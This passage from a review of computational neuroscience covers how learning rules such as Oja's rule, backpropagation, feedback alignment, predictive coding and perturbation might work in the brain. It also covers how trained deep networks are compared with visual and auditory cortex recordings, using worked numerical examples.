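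These guidelines resolve much of the disagreement. Networks often classify objects by texture, whereas people rely on shape. This is a strong objection to a network as a model of how people categorise objects, but a much weaker one to it as a model of firing rates in V4. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether "the network explains vision" and both be right about their own question. That networks are unrealistic is also a weak objection, because every model is unrealistic in some respect. A model should be judged on whether it is accurate about the features that its makers attribute to the brain.

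Some disagreements remain over whether the attributed features are accurate, which is a question of fact, and the evidence doesn't always support them. Sexton and Love (2022), whom Colaço and colleagues cite, fed recorded brain activity into a network and found that even activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when they inserted it at a high layer. This counts against the neat pairing of successive layers with successive brain areas, on which Cao and Yamins rely.

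Under the guidelines, people should also state their definition of explanation, but the guidelines don't specify which definition is best. With a loose enough definition, any accurate model would count as an explanation. One way to choose a definition is by its purpose. Doctors and experimenters want to know what will happen if they damage an area, block a chemical or change an animal's training, and clause (b) of 3M is hard to do without for that. Someone who wants to know why so many animals have similar visual neurons can reasonably use a looser standard.

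### What an explanation of learning would have to name

Cao and Yamins map a trained network onto an adult brain. In their account, one may ignore how the network acquired its weights, because that makes no difference to how an adult monkey responds to a picture in the next fraction of a second. But when the phenomenon to be explained is learning, the training method itself needs a counterpart in the brain.

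Under 3M, an explanation of learning has to specify which synapses change, which types of cell they connect, whether they get stronger or weaker, and when. Improved behaviour alone does not identify these changes, since an animal can get better at a visual task because its visual cortex has changed, because a later area now uses the same signals more effectively, or because the animal has started paying attention.

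An explanation of learning must also identify the signal that directs synaptic change. The signal could be just the activity of the two cells that a synapse joins, a single message sent to the whole circuit, such as an unexpected reward, or a separate error for each neuron. These signals require very different wiring. A more specific signal can assign credit better, but it is harder to see how it reaches the right cell.

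So the account needs to identify where the signal comes from. This is easy in the artificial network, where the correct label supplies the error and backpropagation carries it back through the same weights that carried the picture forward. In a brain, researchers would have to find the cells that carry the signal, trace their route to the synapses, and show how a neuron distinguishes this signal from its ordinary input and links it with the activity it is meant to correct. An animal also usually has no label, so something in its brain or surroundings must supply the standard for comparison.

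Finally, it has to show why the changes improve performance. For small changes, the effect on the objective function is roughly

ΔF ≈ g₁Δw₁ + g₂Δw₂ + … + gₙΔwₙ

where F measures how well the animal does, Δw₁ is the change in the first synapse, and g₁ is how much F would rise for each unit by which that synapse got stronger. Performance improves if the total is positive. Backpropagation calculates every g and changes each weight in proportion to it, so no term is ever negative. A cruder rule can get many terms wrong and still improve performance, as long as the total comes out above zero. This is why an explanation doesn't have to show that the brain computes the gradient. It does have to show that the changes it describes add up to an improvement on the task in question.

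Hebbian plasticity, which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, is a simple account that explains some kinds of learning better than others. The signal that changes a synapse is the joint activity of the two cells it connects, so it comes from the cells themselves. Cells that are often active together then form groups, so that part of a familiar pattern is enough to bring back the rest. For this kind of memory, the account meets all the requirements of an explanation, at least in outline. For learning to tell one kind of object from another, it does not explain why the changes should favour the right answer, because the rule does not depend on whether the answer was right.

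One could also apply the 3M++ conditions to learning, though Cao and Yamins do not. A model would get the same experience as the animal, learn a task that nobody had used to build it, and predict which mistakes the animal makes and in what order they disappear. It would have to match one animal's course of learning about as well as another animal does. Two different learning rules could still produce the same course of learning, so experimenters would also have to interfere with the signal thought to drive it. Blocking the signal should stop learning but leave existing skills intact. Supplying it artificially should change the predicted synapses in the predicted direction, and the animal should improve at whatever the artificial signal rewards.

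## Theoretical work on learning rules and the objectives they serve

Any explanation of learning has to show that many small synaptic changes add up to better performance. This requirement limits the possible changes much less than one might expect.

### Small improvements and the gradient

A small change Δw in one synapse raises performance F by about g × Δw, where g is the slope for that synapse, and with many synapses the separate effects nearly add up. The error comes from terms such as Δw₁ × Δw₂, which shrink faster than the changes themselves: halve the whole step and they fall to a quarter. For a small enough step they no longer matter, which leaves

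ΔF ≈ ΔW·∇F

Here ΔW is the list of changes and ∇F is the gradient, the list of all the g's. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It equals the length of ΔW times the length of ∇F times the cosine of the angle between them.

Take a circuit with two synapses and a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, and compare three steps of length 0.05:

| Step | Changes in the two weights | Angle to the gradient | Gain in F |
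|---|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient | (0.03, 0.04) | 0° | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 |
| First weight only | (0.05, 0) | 53° | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |
| At right angles | (0.04, −0.03) | 90° | 0.12 − 0.12 = 0 |

No step of this length gains more than 0.25, and every small step that gains anything has a positive component along the gradient. This is true whether a circuit calculates the gradient or finds improvements by chance. The last row also matters for experiments because synapses can change a lot at right angles to the gradient with almost no effect on performance. Much of the synaptic change that experimenters measure in a learning animal may therefore have nothing to do with the task.

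Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, proved the stronger result that, given small enough steps, a rule that improves performance can be written exactly as the gradient multiplied by a symmetric positive definite matrix. Such a matrix can stretch the gradient and turn it, but only by less than 90 degrees. The step that changes only the first weight ignores the weight with the larger slope, yet the matrix with rows (0.07, −0.04) and (−0.04, 0.03) turns the gradient (3, 4) into exactly such a step, (0.05, 0).

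The proof also covers rules that temporarily worsen performance, as long as performance has improved by the end of a fixed period. Shoji and colleagues also calculate how unevenly the matrix must stretch different directions. The ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest can be 1 for a step along the gradient, is at least 9 for the step on one weight, and grows without limit as the angle between the step and the gradient approaches 90 degrees.

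Until someone specifies the learning rule, the claim that the brain follows gradients rules out only learning by large jumps and not learning at all. For any other successful learner, a theorist can observe how it changes and then find a matrix under which those changes follow a gradient.

Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* that the steepest direction depends on how distance is measured. They imagine a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map. If the map is sheared sideways, the same method gives a different route up the same mountain.

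Synapses have the same problem, because a synapse's strength depends both on how likely it is to release a packet of transmitter and on how strongly the receiving cell responds to each packet. The steepest direction depends on how much change in one counts as equal to a given change in the other, and each choice gives a different learning rule. For example, a theorist could count raising the release probability from 0.9 to 1 as a longer step than raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, because it might take more energy. Surace and colleagues discuss recordings that fit the simplest choice, but they doubt that there are enough data to rule out a choice based on energy.

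The objective is no easier to identify. The step (0.05, 0) improves every function that rises with the first weight, however it depends on the second. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, conclude that theorists should think of a rule as serving a family of objectives. They write that choosing one objective from the family "reflects the predilections of the theorist, not the system".

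Blake Richards and Konrad Kording, both co-authors of the 2019 framework, draw a much more favourable lesson from the same mathematics in *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients* (2023). They argue that physiologists have always wanted to know which changes in the brain make an animal better at something, and that small changes of this kind correlate with a gradient. On this view, the field was looking for gradient estimates long before anyone described its work that way. In Hebbian plasticity, for example, a synapse does not get stronger if its sending cell was silent. A gradient rule would also leave it unchanged, because a weight that multiplies zero has no effect on the output. Similarly, learning driven by dopamine stops once the animal fully expects the reward, when there is nothing left to improve.

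This claim seems right about what physiologists were after, but it is a weak hypothesis about any particular synapse, because almost no finding in an animal that learns gradually could count against it. The gradient is more useful as a standard for comparing learning rules. Modellers can compute the angle between the changes a rule makes and the gradient, and this angle varies greatly from rule to rule.

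Exact gradients may also serve an animal poorly, because following the gradient for the current task may undo what the animal learned on an earlier one. *Beyond gradients* divides the change in a layer's weights into a part that alters which inputs drive the cells and a part that alters how the cells respond as a group. Controlling the two parts separately can reduce interference between tasks and help learning on one carry over to another, but the weights then take a less direct path to the solution of each task.

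### Oja's rule as a recipe and as an objective

Erkki Oja's rule of 1982 is simple enough to work through in full. A single neuron receives a list of inputs x through a list of weights w, and its output is y = w·x. After each input, the weights change by

Δw = ηy(x − yw)

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The part ηyx is Hebbian, since an input that is active together with the output gets stronger. The part −ηy²w weakens each synapse in proportion to its own strength. Without it the weights would grow forever, because stronger weights produce more output, which strengthens the weights further.

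If the weights are (0.6, 0.8), η is 0.1 and only the first input is active, at x = (2, 0), then the output is 1.2 and the rule changes the weights by about (0.15, −0.12). The second synapse weakens although its input was silent, an effect that an experimenter could look for. The rule uses only the activity of the sending cell, the activity of the receiving cell and the current strength of the synapse, all of which are available at the synapse itself.

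What does the neuron learn in the long run? Suppose the inputs average zero and vary independently, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 1. In matrix form, their covariance is C = diag(4, 1). The variance of the output is then 4w₁² + w₂², and averaging the rule over many inputs gives

average Δw = η(Cw − (w·Cw)w)

At (0.6, 0.8), the output variance is 1.44 + 0.64 = 2.08. The term Cw is (2.4, 0.8), and subtracting 2.08 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.152, −0.864). One average step takes the weights to about (0.715, 0.714) and increases their length from 1 to about 1.01. Any neuron can raise its output variance by making all its weights bigger, so the weights need to be rescaled to length 1 for a fair comparison. The output variance is then about 2.50, up from 2.08.

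The formula ΔF ≈ ΔW·∇F predicts a gain of 0.41, against an actual gain of 0.42. The prediction is the dot product of the step and the gradient of the output variance at the starting point, which is (4.8, 1.6). After ten such steps, the variance is within 1% of 4, the maximum for weights of length 1, and nearly all the weight is on the first input.

It is tempting to say that the rule follows the gradient of output variance, but the averaged rule is not the exact gradient of any function. If it were the gradient of some function G, the rate at which its first component changes with w₂ would equal the rate at which its second changes with w₁, because both would be the same second derivative of G. Leaving out η, the components are

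first: 4w₁ − (4w₁² + w₂²)w₁
second: w₂ − (4w₁² + w₂²)w₂

The first component of the averaged update changes with w₂ at a rate of −2w₁w₂, and the second changes with w₁ at a rate of −8w₁w₂. At (0.6, 0.8) these rates are −0.96 and −3.84. They would be equal for all weights only if both inputs had the same variance. When the weight vector has length 1, the averaged rule points along the gradient of variance per unit of squared length. At other lengths it also pulls the length back towards 1, which isn't needed to maximise that objective.

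The objective shows that the neuron comes to represent the direction in which its inputs vary most, which few people would guess from the rule's formula. It also shows a limit of the rule. Bredenberg and Savin note that this direction depends only on the averages and covariances of the inputs, so the rule can't account for cells that respond to textures or classes of object.

A learning rule predicts which synapses should weaken and what happens if a drug silences the cell. An objective predicts neither and is compatible with many learning rules. Modellers sometimes want only the objective. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, a 2026 study of monkeys trained on objects, uses gradient descent to work out how the visual system should change, but leaves open the mechanism that produces the change.

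### Why backpropagation is awkward in a brain

Oja's rule trains a single neuron without a teaching signal. Most of the learning people want to explain, such as learning to name letters, involves several stages of neurons and some standard of success. The smallest such network is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output. If the input is 1, the weight onto the hidden unit is 1 and the weight onto the output is 2, then the output is 2. If the correct output is 3, the error is 1.

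Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the sending unit's activity times the receiving unit's error. The hidden unit's activity and the output error are both 1, so the output weight changes in proportion to 1 × 1 = 1. The hidden unit's error is the output error times the output weight, which is 1 × 2 = 2. The input activity is 1, so the weight onto the hidden unit changes in proportion to 1 × 2 = 2. The best direction of change is therefore (2, 1), with the earlier weight listed first.

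Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, discuss three problems with doing this in living tissue.

Historically, the main objection to backpropagation as a model of learning in the brain is that it relies on information that isn't available at the synapse being changed. The change in an early weight depends on an error at the output and on the strength of another synapse further along. A real synapse can respond only to chemical and electrical signals that reach it, a constraint theorists call locality.

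The error also has to travel back through the same weight of 2 that carried the signal forward. Axons carry signals one way, so a brain would need a separate return connection of the same strength, and it would have to keep the two equal as both changed. Two-way connections are more common in the cortex than expected by chance, but they aren't universal. Bredenberg and Savin point out a further difficulty with Dale's law, the rule that a neuron's output is generally either all excitatory or all inhibitory. If an excitatory cell connects to an inhibitory one, the forward weight is positive and the return weight is negative, so they can't match.

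Finally, real neurons send spikes. Backpropagation multiplies each error by the slope of the unit's response, and a unit that either fires or doesn't has a slope of zero almost everywhere. One workaround in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons* (2013) is to carry the error back as if the threshold weren't there. The result isn't the true gradient, but it is much less noisy than the paper's unbiased estimate.

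Whittington and Bogacz think newer models overturn what they call a 30-year dogma that backpropagation is too complicated for the brain. These models show that a network of simple parts can approximate backpropagation, but each model requires something that biologists have not established.

### Random feedback

In random feedback, or feedback alignment, errors travel back through fixed random weights unrelated to the forward weights. In the chain, the hidden unit would receive b × 1 instead of 2 × 1, where b is a random number. If b is 0.5, the changes are (0.5, 1), which make an angle of 37 degrees with the best direction, so the network improves immediately. If b is −1, the changes are (−1, 1), and performance gets worse.

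Learning can still recover because the forward weights come to match the feedback. The random feedback pushes the hidden unit's activity in the direction b × error, and the output weight changes in proportion to error × hidden activity. Once the feedback's contribution dominates the activity, the output weight changes in proportion to error × (b × error). The error appears twice, so its sign cancels and the output weight moves towards the sign of b. In the chain with b = −1 and very small steps, the error first grows from 1 to just over 5. Then the output weight turns negative, the feedback starts to reduce the error, and the error falls to zero.

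This detour is worse than in a large network, where random feedback usually starts out nearly at right angles to the gradient. Whittington and Bogacz report that networks with random feedback do well on simple classification tasks, but that concerns about the method remain. Bredenberg and Savin note that simulations support approximations of this kind, although there is no general proof.

### Predictive coding

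Predictive coding pairs each value unit with an error unit. The value unit holds the network's current estimate, and the error unit holds the difference between that estimate and the prediction from the layer below. Without a teaching signal, the values settle at these predictions and all the errors are zero.

When a teacher fixes the output of the chain at 3, the network can no longer satisfy every prediction. The hidden value h moves to a compromise between its input, which predicts 1, and the output, which would need 1.5. It stops moving when the hidden error equals the output error times the weight between them:

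h − 1 = 2 × (3 − 2h)

The solution is h = 1.4, with a hidden error of 0.4 and an output error of 0.2. These errors have the same 2-to-1 ratio as in backpropagation, though nothing outside the network calculated them. Each weight then changes by a Hebbian rule, in proportion to the activity of the sending unit times the error at the receiving unit, which gives changes of (0.4, 0.28). This is within about 8 degrees of the best direction. If the target is 2.1, which leaves less to correct, the difference is under 1 degree.

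The rule is the same whether a teacher is present or not, so the network needs no signal to switch learning on. However, each error unit must pair with exactly one value unit within its layer, which Whittington and Bogacz consider inconsistent with the diffuse connections of the cortex. The basic version also assumes matching weights in both directions, although Bredenberg and Savin cite a later reformulation that removes this requirement between layers. The values must also settle before the weights change, which is hard if the input keeps changing.

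### Errors in dendrites and in time

The shape of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, suggests another solution. They receive much of their input from earlier areas on basal dendrites near the cell body, and much of their feedback from later areas on an apical dendrite that reaches towards the surface of the brain. In dendritic-error theories, signals in the apical dendrite guide how the cell changes during learning.

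A version with inhibitory cells shows how this could work in the chain. The hidden neuron gets feedback from the output through a weight of 2, and a nearby inhibitory cell has learned to predict and cancel this feedback. When the output is 2, the feedback is 4 and the inhibitory cell subtracts 4, leaving nothing. If a teacher pushes the output up to 3, the feedback rises to 6, but the inhibitory cell still subtracts 4. The remaining 2 equals the error from backpropagation, and it arrives at the cell whose synapses need to change.

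The theory depends on accurate cancellation. If the inhibitory cell subtracts 10% too little, it leaves 0.4 on the dendrite even when there is no teacher, and the synapses keep changing. The feedback weight also has to suit the forward weight, as in backpropagation. Bredenberg and Savin report evidence that apical input can trigger plasticity, but very little is known about what the signal represents. Depending on the theory, it is a target for the cell's activity or a prediction of its next state.

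A network can also encode an error as a difference in activity between two moments. In the contrastive learning model, the synapse onto the output weakens in proportion to the product of the two cells' activities while the network makes its guess (1 × 2), and strengthens in proportion to that product once the target has arrived (1 × 3). The net change is 1, the same as in backpropagation. No cell represents an error, but the synapses need a signal that distinguishes the two periods. Whittington and Bogacz mention the brain's slow electrical rhythms as a candidate, but note that it isn't clear that the brain has such a signal.

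### Perturbation

Perturbation rules refine "twiddle", which tries a change and keeps it if it helps, so they need no error for individual neurons. In the earlier example of two synapses with gradient (3, 4), each trial randomly nudges each weight up or down by 0.01. The rule then multiplies the resulting change in F by each weight's nudge and divides by 0.01 squared to estimate that weight's gradient.

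If both nudges go up, F rises by 0.07, and if both go down, F falls by 0.07. The gradient estimate is (7, 7) in both cases. If the nudges go in opposite directions, the estimate is (−1, 1) either way. The four possible estimates average exactly (3, 4), although none of them is close to it.

In a network with n weights, the gradient estimate for each weight is noisy because it includes random contributions from the nudges to the other n − 1. The total variance is n − 1 times the squared length of the gradient, so the network has to average about n trials before the signal is as large as the noise.

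REINFORCE, the best-known rule of this family, uses the randomness of neurons' firing as the nudge. Every synapse receives the same reward signal and combines it with a record of its own recent activity. A brain could plausibly do this, since cells that release dopamine and similar chemicals reach large areas. Bredenberg and Savin report that REINFORCE does better than nudging the weights directly, but gets much worse as the network grows, the stimuli become more complicated or the reward comes later.

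Züge and colleagues found in 2023 that perturbing weights often works as well as or better than perturbing neurons on tasks that last a long time, even though a brain has far fewer neurons than synapses. On these tasks, each neuron needs a new perturbation at every moment, whereas a single perturbation to a weight lasts for the whole trial.

*A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* takes the most optimistic view of these methods. It argues that the brain's noise is a computational resource and that modern versions of the methods can compete with backpropagation in artificial networks. It also acknowledges that they generally need more trials and learn more slowly when there are many parameters.

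### Bias against variance

Ghosh, Körding and Richards (2022), in *Approximate gradient descent and the brain*, assume that the brain is unlikely to follow the gradient perfectly but might use estimates of it. These estimates can be wrong because of bias, which is the difference between their average and the true gradient, or variance, which is how much they scatter from one trial to the next.

Perturbation has almost no bias, provided the nudges are small, but it has high variance. Random feedback has high bias but little variance, because it always gives the same estimate for the same input and weights. Predictive coding has a small bias that shrinks as the error shrinks. The bias of a dendritic rule depends on the feedback weights and on how well the inhibition cancels. In these models, the variance comes mainly from the choice of examples and from noise in the neurons, and it doesn't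 have to grow with the number of synapses.

As a rough calculation, suppose performance has the same curvature in every direction, so that too long a step overshoots, and each rule uses its best step size. If following the exact gradient improves performance by G per step, a rule whose updates are always at an angle θ to the gradient improves it by G × cos²θ, and an unbiased rule that perturbs n weights improves it by G/n on average. A rule that is always off by 84 degrees therefore still gains about 1% of G per step, roughly 10,000 times the average gain from perturbing a million weights.

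Real performance landscapes are much less even than the calculation assumes, and it also leaves out a drawback of bias. Noise averages out over many small steps, whereas a biased rule can settle where its changes are at right angles to the gradient, even though performance could still improve. Even so, it is hard to see how perturbation alone could explain learning in a network as large as a brain. It is more plausible for small circuits, or when another mechanism has already narrowed down what needs to change.

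*Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation* (2025) describes a method for artificial networks that draws random noise at one layer and passes it back through that layer's incoming weights to perturb the layer before. The perturbations then favour directions that matter to the next layer. The resulting gradient estimate is biased, but it does much better than perturbing every unit independently because its variance is much lower. The method's drawback as a theory of the brain is that passing noise back through the forward weights brings back the problem of matching feedback weights to forward weights, which perturbation was supposed to avoid.

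The same paper discusses a puzzling finding about networks that sort images into k classes. Most of the gradient lies along about k directions, yet training that uses only those directions fails to reduce the error, while training that uses only the remaining ones works about as well as usual. One proposed explanation is that the dominant part reflects noise from learning on small batches of examples. If so, a large component along the measured gradient isn't always a sign of useful learning, and the angle is less reliable than the simple formula suggests.

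### What a complete model would need

Bredenberg and Savin list seven things that a normative model of plasticity should do. It should (1) improve a stated objective, (2) use only signals available at the synapse, and (3) fit the known wiring and properties of neurons. It should also (4) link actions to results that come later, (5) let the animal learn while it behaves, if that is what the animal does, (6) keep working as the network and task get bigger, and (7) make predictions that experiments can test. They score the main algorithms on the first six:

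| Algorithm | Kinds of learning shown | Local | Fits the wiring | Handles delays | Learns while acting | Scales up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Unsupervised, supervised, reward | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| REINFORCE | Unsupervised, supervised, reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oja's rule | Unsupervised | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive coding | Unsupervised, supervised | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
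| Wake-Sleep | Unsupervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approximate backpropagation, including random feedback | Unsupervised, supervised (simulations only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the right answer, while unsupervised learning has neither a teacher nor a reward. In the Wake-Sleep algorithm, a network alternates between interpreting its input and generating imagined input.

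"Yes" means that at least one study had shown it, and "no" means none had. The studies behind one row often used different versions of an algorithm, so a row full of yeses doesn't describe any single working model. Some of the entries are also generous. Backpropagation gets a "yes" for wiring, even though Bredenberg and Savin describe how matched weights conflict with Dale's law. Nearly every algorithm gets a "yes" for scale, yet Bredenberg and Savin write that existing plasticity models have great difficulty with natural images.

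REINFORCE needs the least from the brain's wiring, and scaling is the only requirement it fails. Most of the algorithms that scale better need more elaborate feedback, or have only been shown to learn without a teacher or reward. Bredenberg and Savin think it quite likely that several kinds of plasticity work together. They add in the journal version (2024) that a model can be useful without meeting every requirement, as some early models of memory were.

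A theorist can always invent an objective that fits, so Bredenberg and Savin judge an objective by how much it explains and how simple it is. Some learning is also poorly described as optimising an objective. In a Hopfield network, a classic model of Hebbian memory, theorists usually describe the benefit of plasticity in terms of the patterns the network can recall, without saying that plasticity minimises anything.

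Good predictions are hard to find. According to Bredenberg and Savin, the most useful prediction would refute the theory if it turned out false, be practical to test, and distinguish the theory from as many rivals as possible. By that standard, matching forward and backward weights would be a poor test, since most of the models could accommodate them. A synapse that keeps a record of its recent activity until a reward arrives would also be weak evidence, because nearly every model that handles delays assumes one.

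The details of that record are more revealing. In rules related to REINFORCE, it adds up random fluctuations and so should wander unpredictably, whereas in rules that approximate the gradient over time, it should fade at a rate set by the cell's electrical properties.

Recordings of whole neural populations can also help distinguish theories of learning. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, a theoretical paper from 2025, shows that a few averages over groups of neurons, such as how strongly activity correlates with task-relevant variables, can be enough to follow how a network learns. Which averages are enough depends on the architecture and the learning rule, so an experimenter who measures the wrong ones could miss the difference between two theories.

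In the journal version, Bredenberg and Savin consider feedback the most direct way to tell the rules apart. Reward rules predict one signal that is much the same for every cell. Random feedback rules predict a different signal for each cell, carried by connections that don't need to change. Most dendritic theories also predict a different signal for each cell, but carried by connections that change as the animal learns.

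## Comparisons of trained networks with brain recordings

Theories of plasticity differ mainly in the feedback they require, and that feedback is hard to record while an animal learns. Most of the evidence on deep networks and the brain comes from easier studies, in which researchers show the same pictures to a trained network and to an animal that learned to see long ago, then compare the responses.

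### Measuring the match

Suppose an experimenter has recorded one IT neuron's responses to 3,000 photographs and wants to predict them from a weighted sum of the units in one network layer. Cao and Yamins use the same linear rule to compare two monkeys.

The experimenter reserves some of the photographs and uses the others to find the weights a₁ to aₘ that make this total as small as possible:

Σ (r(x) − a₁u₁(x) − … − aₘuₘ(x))² + α(a₁² + … + aₘ²)

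Here r(x) is the neuron's response to photograph x, u₁(x) to uₘ(x) are the responses of the network's units, and Σ adds up the errors over all the photographs in the fit. The first part grows with the prediction errors and the second with the size of the weights. The second part is needed because a layer often has more units than the experimenter has photographs. With 30,000 units and 3,000 photographs, infinitely many combinations of weights reproduce the recording exactly, including its noise, and most of them predict responses to new photographs badly. The experimenter tries several values of α, keeps the one that works best on photographs left out of the fit, and then fixes the weights and measures how well they predict the neuron's responses to the reserved photographs.

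Even a perfect model could not predict a neuron's responses completely, because they vary each time the same photograph is shown. To find out how much is predictable, experimenters show each photograph many times, average each half of the showings separately, and correlate the two averages. If the correlation is 0.6, a standard formula puts the reliability of the overall average at 2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75. About 75% of the variance in the averaged recording reflects the photographs, and the rest is noise. A network that accounts for 36% of the total variance therefore accounts for 36/75, or 48%, of the variance that any model could explain. Researchers usually report this corrected figure for the layer that fits best.

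Representational similarity analysis compares a network with a brain area without fitting weights. For every pair of pictures, the researcher calculates how differently the brain area responds to the two, usually as 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity. A hundred pictures give a list of 4,950 differences. The researcher makes the same list for a layer of the network, and the score is the correlation between the two lists. If the brain area responds almost identically to two dogs but very differently to a dog and a chair, a matching layer has to do the same.

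Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, recommend using similarity analysis and the weighted sum as complementary methods. Similarity analysis avoids estimating thousands of weights, while the weighted sum gives a separate score for each recording site, so researchers can map the fit across the cortex.

The methods can disagree about the same network because a weighted sum measures whether information is available in a layer, while similarity analysis measures how prominent it is. If a layer has one unit that responds to faces and 99 that respond to backgrounds, a weighted sum can still predict a face cell perfectly by giving all the weight to the face unit. In similarity analysis, the 99 background units dominate the list of differences, so the layer looks very different from an area full of face cells.

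### Networks that recognise objects predict IT

Until about 2014, models designed by hand predicted neural responses in the higher visual areas poorly. For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) showed two macaques 5,760 computer-generated pictures of objects from eight categories, such as faces, chairs and planes. They varied each object's position, size and angle, and chose the backgrounds at random so that they gave no clue to the object. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4.

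They also built several thousand small convolutional networks that differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the filters. About 2,000 networks had random settings, about 2,000 had settings optimised for sorting the objects, and about 1,900 had settings optimised for predicting IT. In every group, networks that sorted objects better tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those optimised for sorting. The networks that sorted best also predicted IT as well as those optimised for predicting it, but the networks that predicted IT best were not the best at sorting.

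Yamins and colleagues then searched for a stronger network, using pictures of objects that did not appear in the test pictures. The four-layer network they found matched human performance on the test. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below predicted V4 best, at 51.7%. Part of this match could have arisen because both IT and the network separate categories. But a hypothetical model given only each object's category predicted IT much less well and explained almost none of the variance in V4.

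A network might still earn such a score by exploiting regularities in one set of pictures. Designing new pictures to produce a particular response is a harder test. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) did this in V4 in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*. Every step in a network is a known calculation, so once researchers have matched its units to recording sites, a computer can calculate how to change each pixel to raise the predicted response of a chosen site. These pictures pushed the chosen sites beyond their naturally occurring levels of activity. Bashivan and colleagues could also control groups of sites, imperfectly but more independently than anyone had before.

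Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, extended the method to IT and to ordinary photographs. On the first day, they recorded the responses of about ten sites to natural images and fitted a network to them overnight. They then used the network to calculate small changes to new photographs that should raise the activity of one site and leave the others unchanged. Many of these changes were nearly invisible to a person. On the second day, they showed the monkeys both versions. At one site, the original photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and the altered ones averaged 514.

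In a wider set of tests on three monkeys, the intended change in activity was about two and a half times as large as the unintended change. The network predicted fairly well which changes would be easiest to produce, but it overestimated their size.

These experiments show that the match extends beyond the original photographs, and they may be useful in medicine. But the experimenters changed only the pictures, so a network that produced the same responses through a different mechanism would also pass the test.

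### The same method in hearing

Most of this research is on vision, but the method also works for sound. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) compared brain recordings with nine publicly available audio networks, ten networks of their own, and a standard model made of hand-designed sound filters. The recordings came from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a stand-in for the activity of small blocks of brain tissue. Eight people in one experiment and 20 in another had listened to 165 two-second natural sounds.

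Most networks predicted responses in the auditory cortex better than the filters did. Their middle stages fitted the primary auditory cortex best, and their deeper stages fitted the areas around it. But some networks that were among the best at their engineering task made much worse predictions. Networks trained to recognise speech in background noise did better than networks trained in quiet, and the best predictions came from networks trained on several tasks at once. This supports the idea that the demands of hearing in the real world shape the auditory cortex, since nearly everything people hear comes with noise.

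### Better performance stopped helping

The 2014 result suggested that as engineers improved their networks, neuroscientists would get better models of the brain without extra work. For some years this was roughly true.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that higher accuracy on ImageNet no longer went with better predictions of neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT). They tested 135 networks against IT recordings from two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, but in many positions, so the recordings showed which parts of a photograph drove the neurons. Among the networks that best predicted IT, the more accurate ones predicted it worse. A network with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons as well as one with 84.9%. The neurons responded mostly to faces, other objects and things associated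 with faces, while the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

Linsley and colleagues then added a term to the objective function that rewarded networks for relying on the parts of a photograph that people thought mattered for recognising the object. Players of an online game had marked these parts in 200,000 photographs. The six networks trained this way predicted IT significantly better than the best of the others, without losing accuracy. The fault therefore seems to lie more in the objective and the training data than in the architecture. However, the recordings used 14 photographs per monkey and electrodes in face-selective regions, which is a narrow basis for a claim about IT in general.

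*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), a broader review, found the same reversal on Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that tests networks on neural and behavioural data. Scores for IT rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where the networks explained around half of the variance, and then fell. A 2023 network that outperformed people on ImageNet predicted IT about as well as a small 2019 network.

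The largest study so far found a plateau instead of a decline. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested more than 600 networks on eight sets of recordings, from electrodes in monkeys to fMRI and measurements of electrical and magnetic signals outside the human head. In its simpler form, the curve they fitted is

S = E − A·X^(−α)

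where S is the score, X is the amount of training data, computation or the number of weights, and the other letters are constants that they estimated. The α here has nothing to do with the one in the regression. As X grows, the last term shrinks and the score approaches the ceiling E. If α were 0.5, for example, a network would need four times as much data to halve its distance from the ceiling, and no amount would take it past E. All eight sets of recordings showed a plateau of this kind.

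Gokce and colleagues trained most of their networks under controlled conditions, and larger networks from a public collection followed the same curves. Linsley and colleagues compared networks that differed in many ways at once, so a fall in scores could reflect changes in how engineers train networks rather than accuracy itself. A plateau is therefore the safer conclusion, but in either case better task performance no longer improves the fit to brain recordings.

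*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), an earlier study of over 600 networks, found that the match with human recognition behaviour kept improving with scale after the match with neurons had levelled off.

According to Gokce and colleagues, two other ways of raising the score still work. Training a network partly on brain recordings brings moderate gains, which usually carry over to other recordings. Using more pictures to fit the weighted sum brings the largest gains, and each doubling of the number of pictures adds roughly the same amount. This makes scores from different studies hard to compare, because a network's score can rise without any change to the network.

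### Different networks, similar scores

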